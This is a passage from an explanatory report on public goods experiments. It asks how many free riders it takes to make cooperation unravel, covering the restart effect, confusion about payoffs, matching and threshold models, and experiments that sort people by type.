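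In the fixed groups, average giving rose back to within 0.2 tokens of its level in round one, and six of the 15 people gave exactly what they had given in that round. In the reshuffled groups, average giving rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later. Andreoni concluded that learning probably explains little of the decline, because people seemed to have understood the incentives from the start.

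The original experiment had only three fixed groups, with fifteen people in total, but the result has held up. Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment with groups of four and again found results inconsistent with simple learning. As in the original, the restart had a much larger effect in fixed groups.

The restart effect is also a little hard to explain by conditional cooperation. People in fixed groups had just watched the same partners cut their contributions, so by the Zurich belief rule they should have expected little from them in round eleven. Conditional cooperators would give generously again only if they thought the announcement would lead the others to do the same. Selfish players have a simpler reason to give again, because ten new rounds leave enough time for early giving to pay off, as in Ambrus and Pathak's theory.

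Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, supports the selfish explanation with two variations on the experiment. The restart effect disappeared when people could not see what others gave, and so could not influence each other. It still occurred when people knowingly played with computers whose contributions copied earlier human decisions. He attributes the first result to strategy and the second to confusion.

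It is strange that people contribute after restarting with computers, which they cannot influence, when people stopped contributing once their contributions were invisible. Perhaps they respond to any partner whose choices they can see, even one that cannot respond to them. In an earlier version of the paper, Burton-Chellew reports that contributions rose towards the end of the game if he programmed the computers' contributions to rise. This looks like conditional cooperation in the sense of following what others do, although the motive cannot have been fairness to the computers.

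Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that this pattern doesn't require learning or strategy. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, repaid a loan together in monthly payments, and all members lost future credit if the group didn't repay in full. The share of each payment that groups made on time fell during a loan, rose by an average of 4.2 percentage points when the next loan began, and then fell again, faster with each new loan.

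Borrowers on their fifth loan could hardly have been confused about how the loans worked. In interviews, people talked about becoming "relaxed" and "tired of paying", and Sabin and colleagues attribute the decline to fading motivation and effort. But the lender's staff reminded groups of their duties before each new loan, which may have caused some of the rebound. The incentives also differed from those in the public goods game, where a contributor always loses money on each token. A borrower may gain by paying if that payment determines whether they keep future credit.

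### Better instructions

If confusion explains conditional cooperation with computers, better training should reduce it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, gave participants more training before they played. People then contributed more with other people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed significantly. According to Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, 15 to 25% of the trained players still counted as conditional cooperators with computers. This is far below the 69% in Lausanne. Wang and colleagues think social norms may explain most of what people still contributed with computers.

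The paper drew two critical letters. In the first, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) objected to how the paper measured understanding. Wang and colleagues had asked how much a player should give to earn the most if the others gave 30 units in total, and only 2.5 to 4% of participants got this wrong. But 74% of participants in the second experiment wrongly answered an older question, which asks whether the best amount depends on what the others give. Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should get both right. Some participants may have thought, for instance, that their own choice could affect what the others gave in the same round.

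The 74% may be weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems. In Lausanne, 72% of Burton-Chellew and Guérin's participants also got a version of the older question wrong, and in the separate experiment there, 69% of people conditioned their contributions on those of computers. After the extra training, about as many people got the question wrong, but far fewer conditioned on computers. The misunderstanding that the older question detects is therefore probably not the main reason people match computers. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between people's answers and their types, although Strømland and colleagues note that a sample of 72 was too small to rule one out.

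Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, pointed out that the experiments had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Without one, it is hard to know how much of the difference from earlier results came from the training. They also thought that substantial giving to computers was hard to reconcile with the claim that confusion doesn't matter. In their reply to the first letter, Wang and colleagues argued that researchers should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

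The simplest way to remove confusion about what pays is to tell people. In a Munich experiment with 93 students, some received instructions explaining that giving nothing earns a player the most whatever the others do. Their tables and their contributions over ten rounds did not differ significantly from those of students with standard instructions. But the sample was small, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference in average contributions of at least about 3.4 tokens out of 20.

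### Letting people opt out of the table

Even people who understand the payoffs may fill in a rising table because they see a separate row for every possible contribution by the others and assume that the experimenter wants a different answer in each. Katuščák and Miklánek tested this in Prague with 259 people. To prevent confusion, they used pairs instead of groups of four, provided a printed list of every possible result, and checked a quiz with each participant. Each player had 10 tokens, and the MPCR was 0.75.

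Half of the participants stated how much they would give for each possible contribution by their partner. The other half did the same for each value of a random number from 0 to 10. This second version works as a placebo because the number was unrelated to the partner, so participants had no reason to base their contributions on it. Within each half, some participants had to fill in all eleven responses, while others could choose to give a fixed or random amount instead.

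| Share classified as conditional cooperators | Had to fill in every response | Could opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the partner's contribution | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| Responding to a random number | 28.6% | 4.6% |

More than a quarter of people "cooperated" with a random number when the form required them to respond to it. When the form let them choose not to, the share fell to 4.6%, about what random answers would produce. Offering that choice also lowered the share of conditional cooperators in the real game by 25 percentage points. Katuščák and Miklánek conclude that researchers should always offer it.

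Opting out also took less work, with one ticket to fill in instead of eleven. Some people who would have matched their partner may have opted out to save effort, so 39.7% could be too low. But the gap between the real game and the placebo is about the same in both columns, 36 points in one and 35 in the other, so it is reasonable to think that around a third of these people really wanted to respond to what their partner gave.

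Many of the others behaved the same way whatever their group did. When people could opt out, the share of free riders among those playing the real game rose from 20.0% to 36.5%, and the share of unconditional cooperators rose from 1.7% to 19.0%. If the standard method misses this many people who would give regardless, real groups may contain more members whose contributions a free rider would not reduce.

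With the ordinary form, 65% of participants were conditional cooperators, a higher share than in most earlier experiments. Katuščák and Miklánek suggest the high MPCR may be the reason. If they are right, the mix of types does change with the MPCR, and the slower declines that Burton-Chellew and West found at high returns could be partly due to more people being willing to cooperate, instead of slower learning.

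### What each account implies for a defecting minority

If people react to what others give, removing the free riders should slow the decline, and should stop it if the remaining members match each other fully.

If people are learning what pays, removing the free riders would not stop cooperation from decaying. Contributors would still lose money on every token they contributed, and they would eventually notice. Free riders could still speed up the learning, because they always earn the most in their group and so give others an example to follow. The damage they did would then depend on whether the others could see their earnings.

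Many people probably fall between these two descriptions. Someone who matches others because she wrongly thinks it pays will contribute less when free riders lower the average, just as a fair-minded person would. Unlike the fair-minded person, though, she will also stop matching generous partners once she understands the game.

An agent that understands the payoffs from the start has nothing to learn from its earnings. If it cares only about its own return, it will give nothing in the first round. If it does contribute, it already knows the cost, so seeing its earnings gives it no new reason to stop. Cooperation in a population of such agents would therefore not decline through learning. A defecting minority could still cause cooperation to collapse, but only if the agents based their own contributions on what they saw others do.

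## What share of defectors does the theory say is enough?

The number of defectors it takes to ruin cooperation depends on how the other players respond to them. A single defector is enough under some assumptions, while under others almost a third of a population can defect and the rest will keep giving something. The populations in the examples below are invented, except where the numbers come from a study.

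### Everyone else matches the average

Take a large population in which a share *f* never gives anything and everyone else gives exactly what the average member gave in the last round. If *f* is 10% and the average was 10 tokens, the 90% who match give 10 tokens each, which makes the new average 9. They then give 9, the average falls to 8.1, and so on. After *t* rounds,

average contribution = starting average × (1 − *f*)ᵗ.

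| Share of defectors | Rounds until giving halves | Giving left after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 90% |
| 5% | 13.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 35% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 11% |

Contributions eventually fall to zero whenever the share of defectors, *f*, is above zero, so there is no tipping threshold. The share only determines how long the decline takes. There can still appear to be a threshold over a short period, since someone who watched for ten rounds would probably call 1% defectors harmless and 20% ruinous.

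The decline is slower if the matchers, like the participants in Zurich, move their expectations only about 42% of the way towards what they last saw. Their giving is then multiplied by 1 − 0.42*f* each round, and it halves in about 33 rounds with 5% defectors, 16 with 10% and 8 with 20%.

In small groups, giving declines faster than you would expect from the share of defectors, because each player responds to the average of the other members' giving, which excludes her own. In a group of four with one defector, each matcher sees two other matchers and one person giving nothing, so her giving falls by a third each round, although defectors are only a quarter of the group. With *d* defectors among *n* players, each round multiplies the matchers' giving by 1 − *d*/(*n* − 1).

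All of this assumes that defectors give nothing from the start. In Ambrus and Pathak's experiments, the selfish players, identified from separate gift-giving games, stopped contributing between rounds five and six on average. Reciprocal players stopped about two rounds later. If defectors behave this way, their effective share is small at first and grows as the end of the game approaches.

### Some people give whatever happens

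A few unconditional cooperators are enough to stop the decline before it reaches zero. Suppose a share *u* of the population always gives its whole endowment, and a share *m* gives *k* times the last average. The rest are defectors. If *A* is average giving as a fraction of the endowment, then

next round's *A* = *u* + *mk* × this round's *A*.

Giving stops changing when both sides are equal, which happens at

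*A* = *u* / (1 − *mk*).

With 10% unconditional cooperators, 60% perfect matchers (*k* = 1) and 30% defectors, cooperation unravels only partially, and average giving settles at 0.1 / 0.4, or 25% of the endowment. If the average starts at 50%, it falls to 40%, then 34%, then about 30%, with each drop 60% as large as the one before. The unconditional cooperators supply only 10 of the final 25 percentage points, and the matchers supply the other 15 in response.

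When the matchers are perfect, the formula simplifies to *u* / (*u* + *f*), so giving depends only on the ratio of unconditional cooperators to defectors. If the two groups are the same size, giving is half the endowment, whether each group is 10% of the population or 1%. If only 1% of people give unconditionally, 5% defectors bring giving down to 17%. The first few defectors reduce giving the most. With 10% unconditional cooperators, going from no defectors to 10% lowers giving from the full endowment to half, and going from 10% to 30% lowers it to a quarter.

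Imperfect matching changes this a lot. The table shows where giving settles, as a percentage of the endowment, with unconditional cooperators held at 10%.

| How much matchers pass on (*k*) | No defectors | 10% defectors | 30% defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.425 | 16% | 15% | 13% |

In the last row, which uses the slope of the average Zurich table, defectors hardly matter because the matchers lose most of the cooperation even without them. Defectors do the most harm among people who match closely, who are also the people who would cooperate best without defectors.

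The value of *k* is uncertain. It is about 0.77 in the Zurich estimates for actual play. In Ambrus and Pathak's restarted games, players gave 0.73 units more in round two for each extra unit the others had given on average in round one. But generous people may also expect generosity from others, so part of the link between beliefs and contributions may come from personality. Smith (2025), in *Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions*, used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of beliefs and found it about half as large as ordinary estimates suggest.

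If the same correction applied to Zurich, *k* would be about 0.38. With 10% unconditional cooperators, adding 30% defectors would lower giving from 15% of the endowment to 13%. With *k* at the uncorrected 0.77, giving would fall from 33% to 19%.

The share of unconditional cooperators is just as uncertain. In the Prague experiment, it was 1.7% with the ordinary form and 19.0% when participants could opt out. Suppose a large population has the same mix of types as the experiment, and that unconditional cooperators give everything, conditional cooperators match the average contribution exactly and everyone else gives nothing. Giving then settles at 5% of the endowment with the ordinary form's shares and at 32% with the opt-out shares, even though the opt-out shares include almost twice as many free riders. The layout of a form can therefore change the forecast more than a large change in the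 number of defectors.

### Cooperators who dislike unequal earnings

So far the matchers have followed a rule without any reason for following it. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), derive conditional cooperation from a dislike of unequal earnings. In a group of *n* players, someone who earns *x*ᵢ has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − [αᵢ / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

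where both sums run over all the other players *j*. The first sum adds up how far she is behind the players who earn more than she does, and α measures how much that bothers her. The second adds up how far she is ahead of the others, and β measures how much that bothers her. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is never larger than α. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce her lead over another player.

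In the standard game, where the MPCR is 0.4, suppose that one of the four players gives nothing and the other three give all 20 tokens, so that the free rider earns 20 more than each of them. One of the contributors considers giving one token less:

- She gains 0.6 tokens in money.
- She closes her gap with the free rider by one token, which is worth α/3 to her.
- She moves one token ahead of each of the other two contributors, which costs her 2β/3.

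She keeps giving only if 2β/3 is at least 0.6 + α/3, that is, if 2β is at least 1.8 + α. Since α is at least as large as β, this would require a β of at least 1.8, but Fehr and Schmidt assume β is below 1. So she cuts her contribution however fair-minded she is. The same reasoning applies to the other contributors, so one free rider is enough to end cooperation in the group.

Fehr and Schmidt prove a general version. They count as a free rider anyone whose β is below 1 − MPCR, since such a person does best by giving nothing even when everybody else gives everything. Let *d* be the number of these players. If

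*d* / (*n* − 1) > MPCR / 2,

the only equilibrium is for everyone to give nothing. An equilibrium here is a combination of contributions that no player would want to change on her own.

At an MPCR of 0.4 the limit is 20% of the other players, so in a large group about 20% free riders are enough to end cooperation. In a group of six or fewer, one free rider is enough. Splitting people into small groups can therefore hurt or help cooperation. If 10% of a large population are free riders and everyone shares one pot, the free riders are below the limit. If the same people form random groups of four, about 34% of the groups contain at least one free rider and lose all cooperation, but the rest have no free riders to disrupt them.

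Staying below the limit does not guarantee cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt show that contributions can survive if every player who isn't a free rider satisfies

*d* / (*n* − 1) < (MPCR + β − 1) / (α + β).

A large α makes cooperation harder to sustain, because someone who hates being exploited tolerates fewer free riders. When players can punish each other, though, the same dislike helps sustain cooperation. The 20% limit is the best possible case, in which contributors dislike being ahead almost as much as the theory allows and dislike being behind no more than that. More ordinary preferences give much lower limits. The last two columns apply the survival condition to the types of fair-minded people that Fehr and Schmidt assume in their calculations.

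| MPCR | Free riders that rule out cooperation for certain | Most that people with α = 1, β = 0.6 tolerate | Most that people with α = 4, β = 0.6 tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Over 20% | None | None |
| 0.5 | Over 25% | 6% | 2% |
| 0.75 | Over 37.5% | 22% | 8% |

Even when the survival condition holds, giving nothing remains an equilibrium, because a lone contributor loses money and also falls behind everyone else. The contributors can settle on any common amount between zero and their full endowment, but they need to expect the same amount from each other, and the theory doesn't explain how they come to do so. A group with few enough free riders can still fail because its members think there are more of them, or because each expects the others to stop contributing.

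### Does this fit how people behave?

Fehr and Schmidt used results from the ultimatum game to estimate how common each type is. In that game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. They concluded that about 40% of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have a β of 0.25 or less. At an MPCR of 0.5, cooperation is possible only if all four members of a group have a β of 0.6. The chance of this in a randomly drawn group is 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so nearly all groups should end up giving nothing.

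Fehr and Schmidt compared this with the final rounds of earlier experiments, in which 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. That is fairly close, although more than a quarter still gave something. They also acknowledge that a theory of equilibrium cannot explain how contributions change from round to round, so it does not explain the decline.

A more direct test suggests that their numbers are too pessimistic. For *What are the equilibria in public-good experiments?* (2017), Irenaeus Wolff asked 236 experienced participants in Konstanz how much they would give in a three-player game with an MPCR of 0.5, for every combination of contributions by the other two players. He then worked out the equilibria for every possible group of three participants. A combination counted as an equilibrium if each person's contribution matched their stated response to the other two.

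| Equilibria in groups of three | By people's stated responses | By Fehr and Schmidt's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Only zero giving | 60% | 94% |
| More than one equilibrium | 38% | 6% |

About 21% of the groups had both an equilibrium in which everyone gave nothing and one in which contributions averaged at least 80% of the endowment. Free riders still seem to have done a lot of harm. They made up 23% of the participants, so about 46% of random groups of three would contain none, and about 40% of the groups had an equilibrium with positive giving. The two shares would be roughly this close if a single free rider usually left a group of three without such an equilibrium, although the match could be a coincidence.

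The result doesn't explain why groups that could cooperate at a high level usually don't by the end of a repeated game. Wolff (2025) tentatively suggests a reason in *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"*. Equilibria calculated in this way predicted choices in single-round games better than other theories of social preferences did, especially in two-player games. When there were several equilibria, participants most often chose the one that was best for everybody, but many chose differently. Wolff thinks that people in repeated games probably disagree in the same way in the first round. Some then get less than they expected, and contributions fall through the adjustment that Fischbacher and Gächter measured. If he is right, some groups fail with few or no free riders, and agreeing beforehand on what to aim for might prevent this.

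### Cooperators with a breaking point

In Fehr and Schmidt's theory, a small change in the number of free riders can end all cooperation, but the theory doesn't describe how a group moves from one state to the other. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives a simple sociological model of such a process. People choose between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out of it. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others who must join before she does.

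Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One of them will riot whatever happens, one will join when there is 1 rioter, one when there are 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person needed to see 2 rioters instead of 1, nobody would join the first. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker.

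In general, if *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r* is the share who have joined, then

next round's *r* = *F*(this round's *r*).

The same model works for quitting. Granovetter adapted it from Thomas Schelling's work on segregation, in which people leave a neighbourhood once enough others of their own colour have left. *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013) draws the same parallel between Schelling's tolerance for staying and Granovetter's threshold for joining. Applied to cooperation, each person keeps cooperating until the share of defectors passes her tolerance. If a share *c* of the population is committed to defecting from the start, then

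next round's defectors = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*(this round's defectors).

Suppose everyone else's tolerances follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so the average cooperator quits only when two in five people defect. The table shows two such populations over time, starting when only the committed defectors defect.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
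|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defectors, if 10% are committed | 10% | 12% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Defectors, if 13% are committed | 13% | 16% | 18% | 21% | 28% | 37% | 49% | 76% | 99% |

With 10% committed defectors, a few intolerant people stop cooperating and the rest continue, but with 13%, nearly everyone ends up defecting. The tipping threshold is about 12%, far below the average tolerance of 40%. The collapse starts slowly. At 13%, the total share of defectors rises by about one percentage point a round from round three to round eight, and most of the cooperation disappears between rounds 12 and 15. An experiment that stopped after ten rounds would have recorded a modest decline.

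### Why the spread of tolerances matters

The least tolerant cooperators quit first, and the average tolerance is a poor guide to how many of them there are. If tolerance averages 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points, fewer than 1% of cooperators would quit when 15% of the group defects. With the same average and a standard deviation of 20 points, about 11% would. Each person who quits adds to the number of defectors everyone else sees, which brings the next least tolerant people closer to quitting.

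| Mean tolerance | Standard deviation (points) | Committed defectors needed to tip the population |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 28% |
| 40% | 10 | 20% |
| 40% | 15 | 12% |
| 40% | 20 | 5% |
| 50% | 20 | 17% |

If everyone had the same tolerance of 40%, it would take 40% defectors to make cooperation collapse. The threshold falls as tolerances vary more. Above a standard deviation of about 24 points, cooperation collapses without any committed defectors, because enough cooperators have almost no tolerance. The population in the last row is more tolerant on average than the one in the second row, but a smaller share of defectors is enough to make its cooperation collapse because its tolerances vary more.

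Granovetter found the same effect in his riot example. With normally distributed thresholds averaging 25%, a crowd of 100 produces about six rioters when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone riots when it is just above. He could find no sociological explanation for this jump, which comes purely from how individual thresholds add up. When the spread is very wide, the number of rioters falls again because more people will never join.

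A population can also tip without gaining any committed defectors. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* contrasts Schelling, who looked for all the points at which a population could settle, with Granovetter, who asked where it ends up if it starts at zero. The example population with 10% committed defectors normally settles at 13% defecting, but if a bad round temporarily pushes that share above about 26%, it settles with nearly everyone defecting.

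Once nearly everyone has stopped cooperating, removing the committed defectors doesn't reverse the collapse, because the remaining people still see far more defection than they can tolerate. But in a population of perfect matchers with some unconditional cooperators, giving would start to recover as soon as the defectors left.

### How fragile is the threshold model?

These sensitive results may depend a lot on the model's simplifications. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) criticises the model as unrealistic because, under commonly assumed threshold distributions such as the normal one, it usually ends with nobody or everybody acting. In the paper's extended version, people respond only to their neighbours in a network, and the population can settle with only some of the undecided people active. A defecting minority might then cause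 cooperation to collapse in part of the network but not everywhere.

Granovetter tried giving friends more influence than strangers. In the crowd where one person riots, this rarely added more than five or ten rioters. But in the crowd where all 100 riot, the chain depends on every person in it, so almost any pattern of friendships could stop it, and the most common result was a single rioter.

Chance also matters when groups are small. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99%. Everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly, but 37% of the random crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% stop after one person. Two groups from the same population can therefore end up in opposite states, and an observer might wrongly attribute the difference to the people or the setting. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's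 Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) also finds that minor changes in the thresholds can produce completely different outcomes in finite groups with one instigator.

People who don't follow their thresholds exactly may be easier to predict as a group. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups, presumably because a gap between thresholds matters less if someone occasionally acts before her threshold is reached. If the same applies to people withdrawing cooperation, such a gap would protect cooperation less than the original model suggests.

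### When a threshold exists

A population tips only if, over some range of defector shares, one more defector makes more than one other person withdraw. In the example with a 12% threshold, this range runs from about 20% to 60% defectors. Below it, each new defector causes less than one further withdrawal, so the withdrawals die out. Among matchers, a one-token fall in average giving lowers the next average by *mk* tokens. Since *mk* is below 1 if there are any defectors, the losses get smaller each round and giving settles without a sudden drop.

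The evidence from Zurich points to this gradual kind of decline. If everyone in a large population sees only the average contribution, the next average depends only on how much people give in response, on average. In Zurich, that average response fell well short of fully matching what others gave. A large population of such people should therefore slide towards a low level of giving whatever the share of defectors, with no tipping point.

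But a table of responses to averages could miss abrupt reactions to individual free riders. In Wolff's example, a player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and a β above 0.5 is in a group of three with an MPCR of 0.5. The player contributes 8 tokens if the other two contribute 8 each, but nothing if one contributes 0 and the other 16. The average is the same in both cases, so the Zurich table would have had one row for them. If many people react like this, visible free riders could cause a sharper collapse than the tables imply.

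The share of defectors that is enough therefore depends on the rest of the group. Ten percent would eventually end all giving among perfect matchers, but would only halve it if another 10% gave unconditionally. Among people with an average tolerance of 40%, the same 10% would do little harm if tolerances had a standard deviation of 15 points, but would lead nearly everyone to stop cooperating if the standard deviation were 20 points.

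## How much harm do a few free riders do in experiments?

The harm a free rider does is hard to measure in most public goods experiments, because groups form at random and researchers often infer who the free riders are from the same contributions they want to explain. Some experimenters have avoided both problems by identifying people's types first and then controlling who plays with whom.

### Groups with zero to three selfish members

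De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2015), in *One bad apple?*, used strategy-method tables to identify conditional cooperators and selfish people, who always gave nothing or a nominal amount. They later invited these two types back to play 15 rounds in fixed groups of three, with zero to three selfish members per group. The researchers told about half of the groups how many members of each type they had.

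Groups with more selfish members did worse for two reasons. The selfish members gave less themselves (a direct loss), and they led the conditional cooperators to give less (an induced loss). The induced loss grew with the number of selfish members. Telling people the mix of types in their group did not change these results.

The 2009 draft of *One Bad Apple* reports results for 102 participants, who each had 20 tokens a round. The MPCR was 0.5, so one complete free rider wipes out the benefit of cooperating for the other two players. If those two contribute everything, the pot pays each of them 20 tokens, which is what they would have had by keeping their tokens, and the free rider ends up with 40.

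The table shows average contributions in round one.

| Selfish members | Groups told the mix | Groups not told the mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 16.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 of 3 | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| 2 of 3 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The 16.0 in the top row is weak evidence for the draft's inference that conditional cooperators need to know there are no selfish people in their group before they give generously. It comes from only nine people. In a single practice round before the researchers told anyone anything, they had already given 13.8 tokens on average, compared with 9.5 for the 15 cooperators who never learned the mix. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore existed before the information could have caused it, which fits the published conclusion that information didn't matter.

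The right-hand column measures the direct loss fairly cleanly. These people knew nothing about their groupmates and had not yet seen what they gave, so the differences can only reflect who was in each group. If each selfish member gave less and affected nobody else, contributions would fall in a straight line, from 9.5 to 7.8, 6.1 and 4.4, and the actual numbers are close to that. Each selfish member lowers the group's average by about 1.7 tokens, which is less than you might expect because people with selfish tables still gave something. Over all 15 rounds, they gave nothing in 67% of their decisions, compared with 19% for conditional cooperators.

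### How the induced loss builds up

The induced loss can only start in round two, once people have seen a result. Suppose three full matchers each give 12 tokens, and a complete free rider replaces one of them. The group immediately loses 12 of its 36 tokens, which is the direct loss. If the two remaining matchers move their expectations 42% of the way towards what they see, as people did in Zurich, their giving falls by about a fifth each round. After three rounds they give about 6 tokens each, so the group has lost another 12. From then on, most of the loss comes from the cooperators' reaction. Real losses should build up more slowly, because few people match fully and most selfish people give something in at least one round.

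In the draft's statistical analysis, conditional cooperators gave more when they expected more from their groupmates. In the simplest version, the number of cooperators in the group had no clear further effect on how much they gave once the researchers accounted for these expectations. People seem to respond to what their groupmates do, and a label that identifies someone as selfish seems to add little.

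Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts much more damage than this, since at an MPCR of 0.5 a single free rider is enough to rule out cooperation in a group of three. Yet de Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect as "gradual rather than all-or-nothing." They also compared a model in which each additional cooperator raises the group's contributions by the same amount with one that estimates contributions separately for each mix of cooperators and selfish members. If the first selfish member had done most of the damage, the second model should have fitted better, but it fitted almost no better. The comparison holds people's expectations of each other constant, so it could miss a sudden change in them.

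### Cooperators who disappoint each other

De Oliveira and colleagues had expected groups of three conditional cooperators, with no selfish members, to give everything, but contributions in these groups declined too.

The draft attributes this to people cutting their contributions when their groupmates gave less than expected, but raising them by less when their groupmates gave more. If so, ordinary ups and downs would slowly lower contributions even in a group where nobody is selfish. The estimates only weakly support this. People cut their next contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token their groupmates gave below expectations, and raised it by 0.054 for each token above. The two numbers differ by far less than their margins of error.

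Imperfect matching, which was enough to cause a decline in the Zurich simulations, is a simpler explanation.

### When like meets like

Gächter and Thöni got a very different result with groups of cooperators. For *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People* (2005), they had students in St. Gallen play a single round with strangers in groups of three, with an endowment of 20 tokens and an MPCR of 0.6. They then ranked everyone in the session by contribution and put the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told the students how the groups were formed and what their new groupmates had contributed, and each group then played ten rounds together. Other students played the same ten rounds in random groups.

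| | Gave in the single round | Average over ten rounds, sorted groups | Average over ten rounds, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third of groups | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle third | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom third | 0.8 | About 8 | About 5 |
| All groups | – | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The last column divides the random groups into thirds by how much they gave over the ten rounds. This makes the comparison demanding, because the top sorted groups had to beat the random groups that gave the most.

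Both sets of groups drew on the same kind of students, so the share of selfish people and the direct loss should be about the same in both. Sorting still raised average giving by 4.4 tokens, or 46%. This difference is an estimate of how much a population loses when low contributors mix with everyone else instead of playing among themselves.

The 4.4 tokens reflect more than the cooperators' reaction to free riders, because the lowest contributors also gave more when they played with each other. Gächter and Thöni suggest that these players saw there was nobody to exploit and realised they would have to cooperate to earn anything. Their cooperation was strategic and had collapsed entirely by the last round.

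Cooperation lasted in the top groups. Some members gave less in round ten, but the median contribution was still the full 20 tokens. The middle groups began at about the same level as the middle third of the random groups and then increased their contributions. Many of these people may have held back in the single round because they feared free riders, and given more once they saw that their group had no serious free riders.

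This is evidence against the view that contributions fall because people learn which choices earn them more. Every token contributed cost its giver 0.4 tokens, yet most people in the top groups did not cut back over ten rounds. The evidence is not conclusive, because by Burton-Chellew and West's measure a player's influence over her own earnings in this game is only 25%, so learning from earnings should be slow. Average giving in the random groups also stayed fairly stable until round eight. But by the final round, contributions differed sharply between the top, middle and bottom sorted groups, and no longer differed significantly among the random ones. If people were learning only from the payoffs, they should have ended up contributing roughly the same amount in all the groups, since they were playing the same game.

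Cooperation lasted in St. Gallen but declined among de Oliveira's conditional cooperators partly because the two experiments selected different people. A student who gives 18 tokens to strangers in a game she will play once is willing to contribute a lot, and either expects others to do the same or doesn't care whether they do. A table of contributions that rise with other people's shows only that someone responds to others. The top groups in St. Gallen also knew exactly how generous their groupmates had been, so they could start with high expectations, and each token they contributed cost them a little less.

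### Does it matter that people know?

Grouping people by how much they contribute seems to help cooperation even when they don't know about it. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, grouped people this way without telling them. They found that a person's first contribution is a useful measure of her disposition to cooperate. In an earlier version of the paper, they predicted that putting cooperative people together would raise their contributions and, in some circumstances, sustain them.

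Burlando and Guala reported a similar benefit in 2005. They used several tasks to classify people, then brought them back a week later to play in groups of a single type. Conditional cooperators gave more than free riders and less than unconditional cooperators. De Oliveira and colleagues note that it is unclear how much these participants knew about the grouping.

How experimenters identify the cooperators seems to matter more. Gächter and Thöni mention a 1999 study by Ockenfels and Weimann that sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds of a repeated game and found that the sorting had no effect on cooperation. Contributions in a repeated game are a poor guide to type, so a group of "cooperators" chosen this way could easily include several people who aren't cooperators.

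### Free riders follow the cooperators

Outside the laboratory, usually nobody sorts people into groups, so cooperators have to find each other. In *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019) surveyed 62 studies of group formation and found that cooperators are very sensitive to free riders however the groups form. On average, groups that people formed themselves cooperated no more than groups put together by an experimenter. Cooperators who could choose their group were also no more likely to end up with other cooperators.

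In an experiment by Ehrhart and Keser, which the survey describes, nine people played 30 rounds and could pay a fee to switch groups or start a new one. Groups with high contributions attracted newcomers, many of them free riders, and contributions in those groups then fell. The cooperators left to start again elsewhere, and the free riders followed. A few free riders can therefore harm several groups in turn if nothing keeps them out.

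In a later experiment by Robbett, the players who benefited most from the public good moved away from low contributors even when staying would have cost them nothing. Guido and colleagues conclude that much of this movement comes from a plain dislike of being with free riders.

Cooperators do better if joining their group requires a sacrifice that free riders are unwilling to make. Brekke and colleagues let people choose between a group whose members received a small bonus and one where the same sum went to the Red Cross. More generous people tended to choose the charity group, where contributions were higher and stayed stable in a 20-round part of the experiment. When the experimenters removed the donation, so that people who joined that group simply gave up the bonus, almost nobody joined and cooperation broke down.

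Aimone and colleagues separated people without using a charity. They let participants give up part of the return on the money they kept for themselves, then grouped those who gave up similar amounts. Cooperative people gave up more, so they ended up together. All of these methods protect cooperators without changing how free riders behave, whereas expelling or punishing free riders can give them a reason to contribute.

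### One person who stands out

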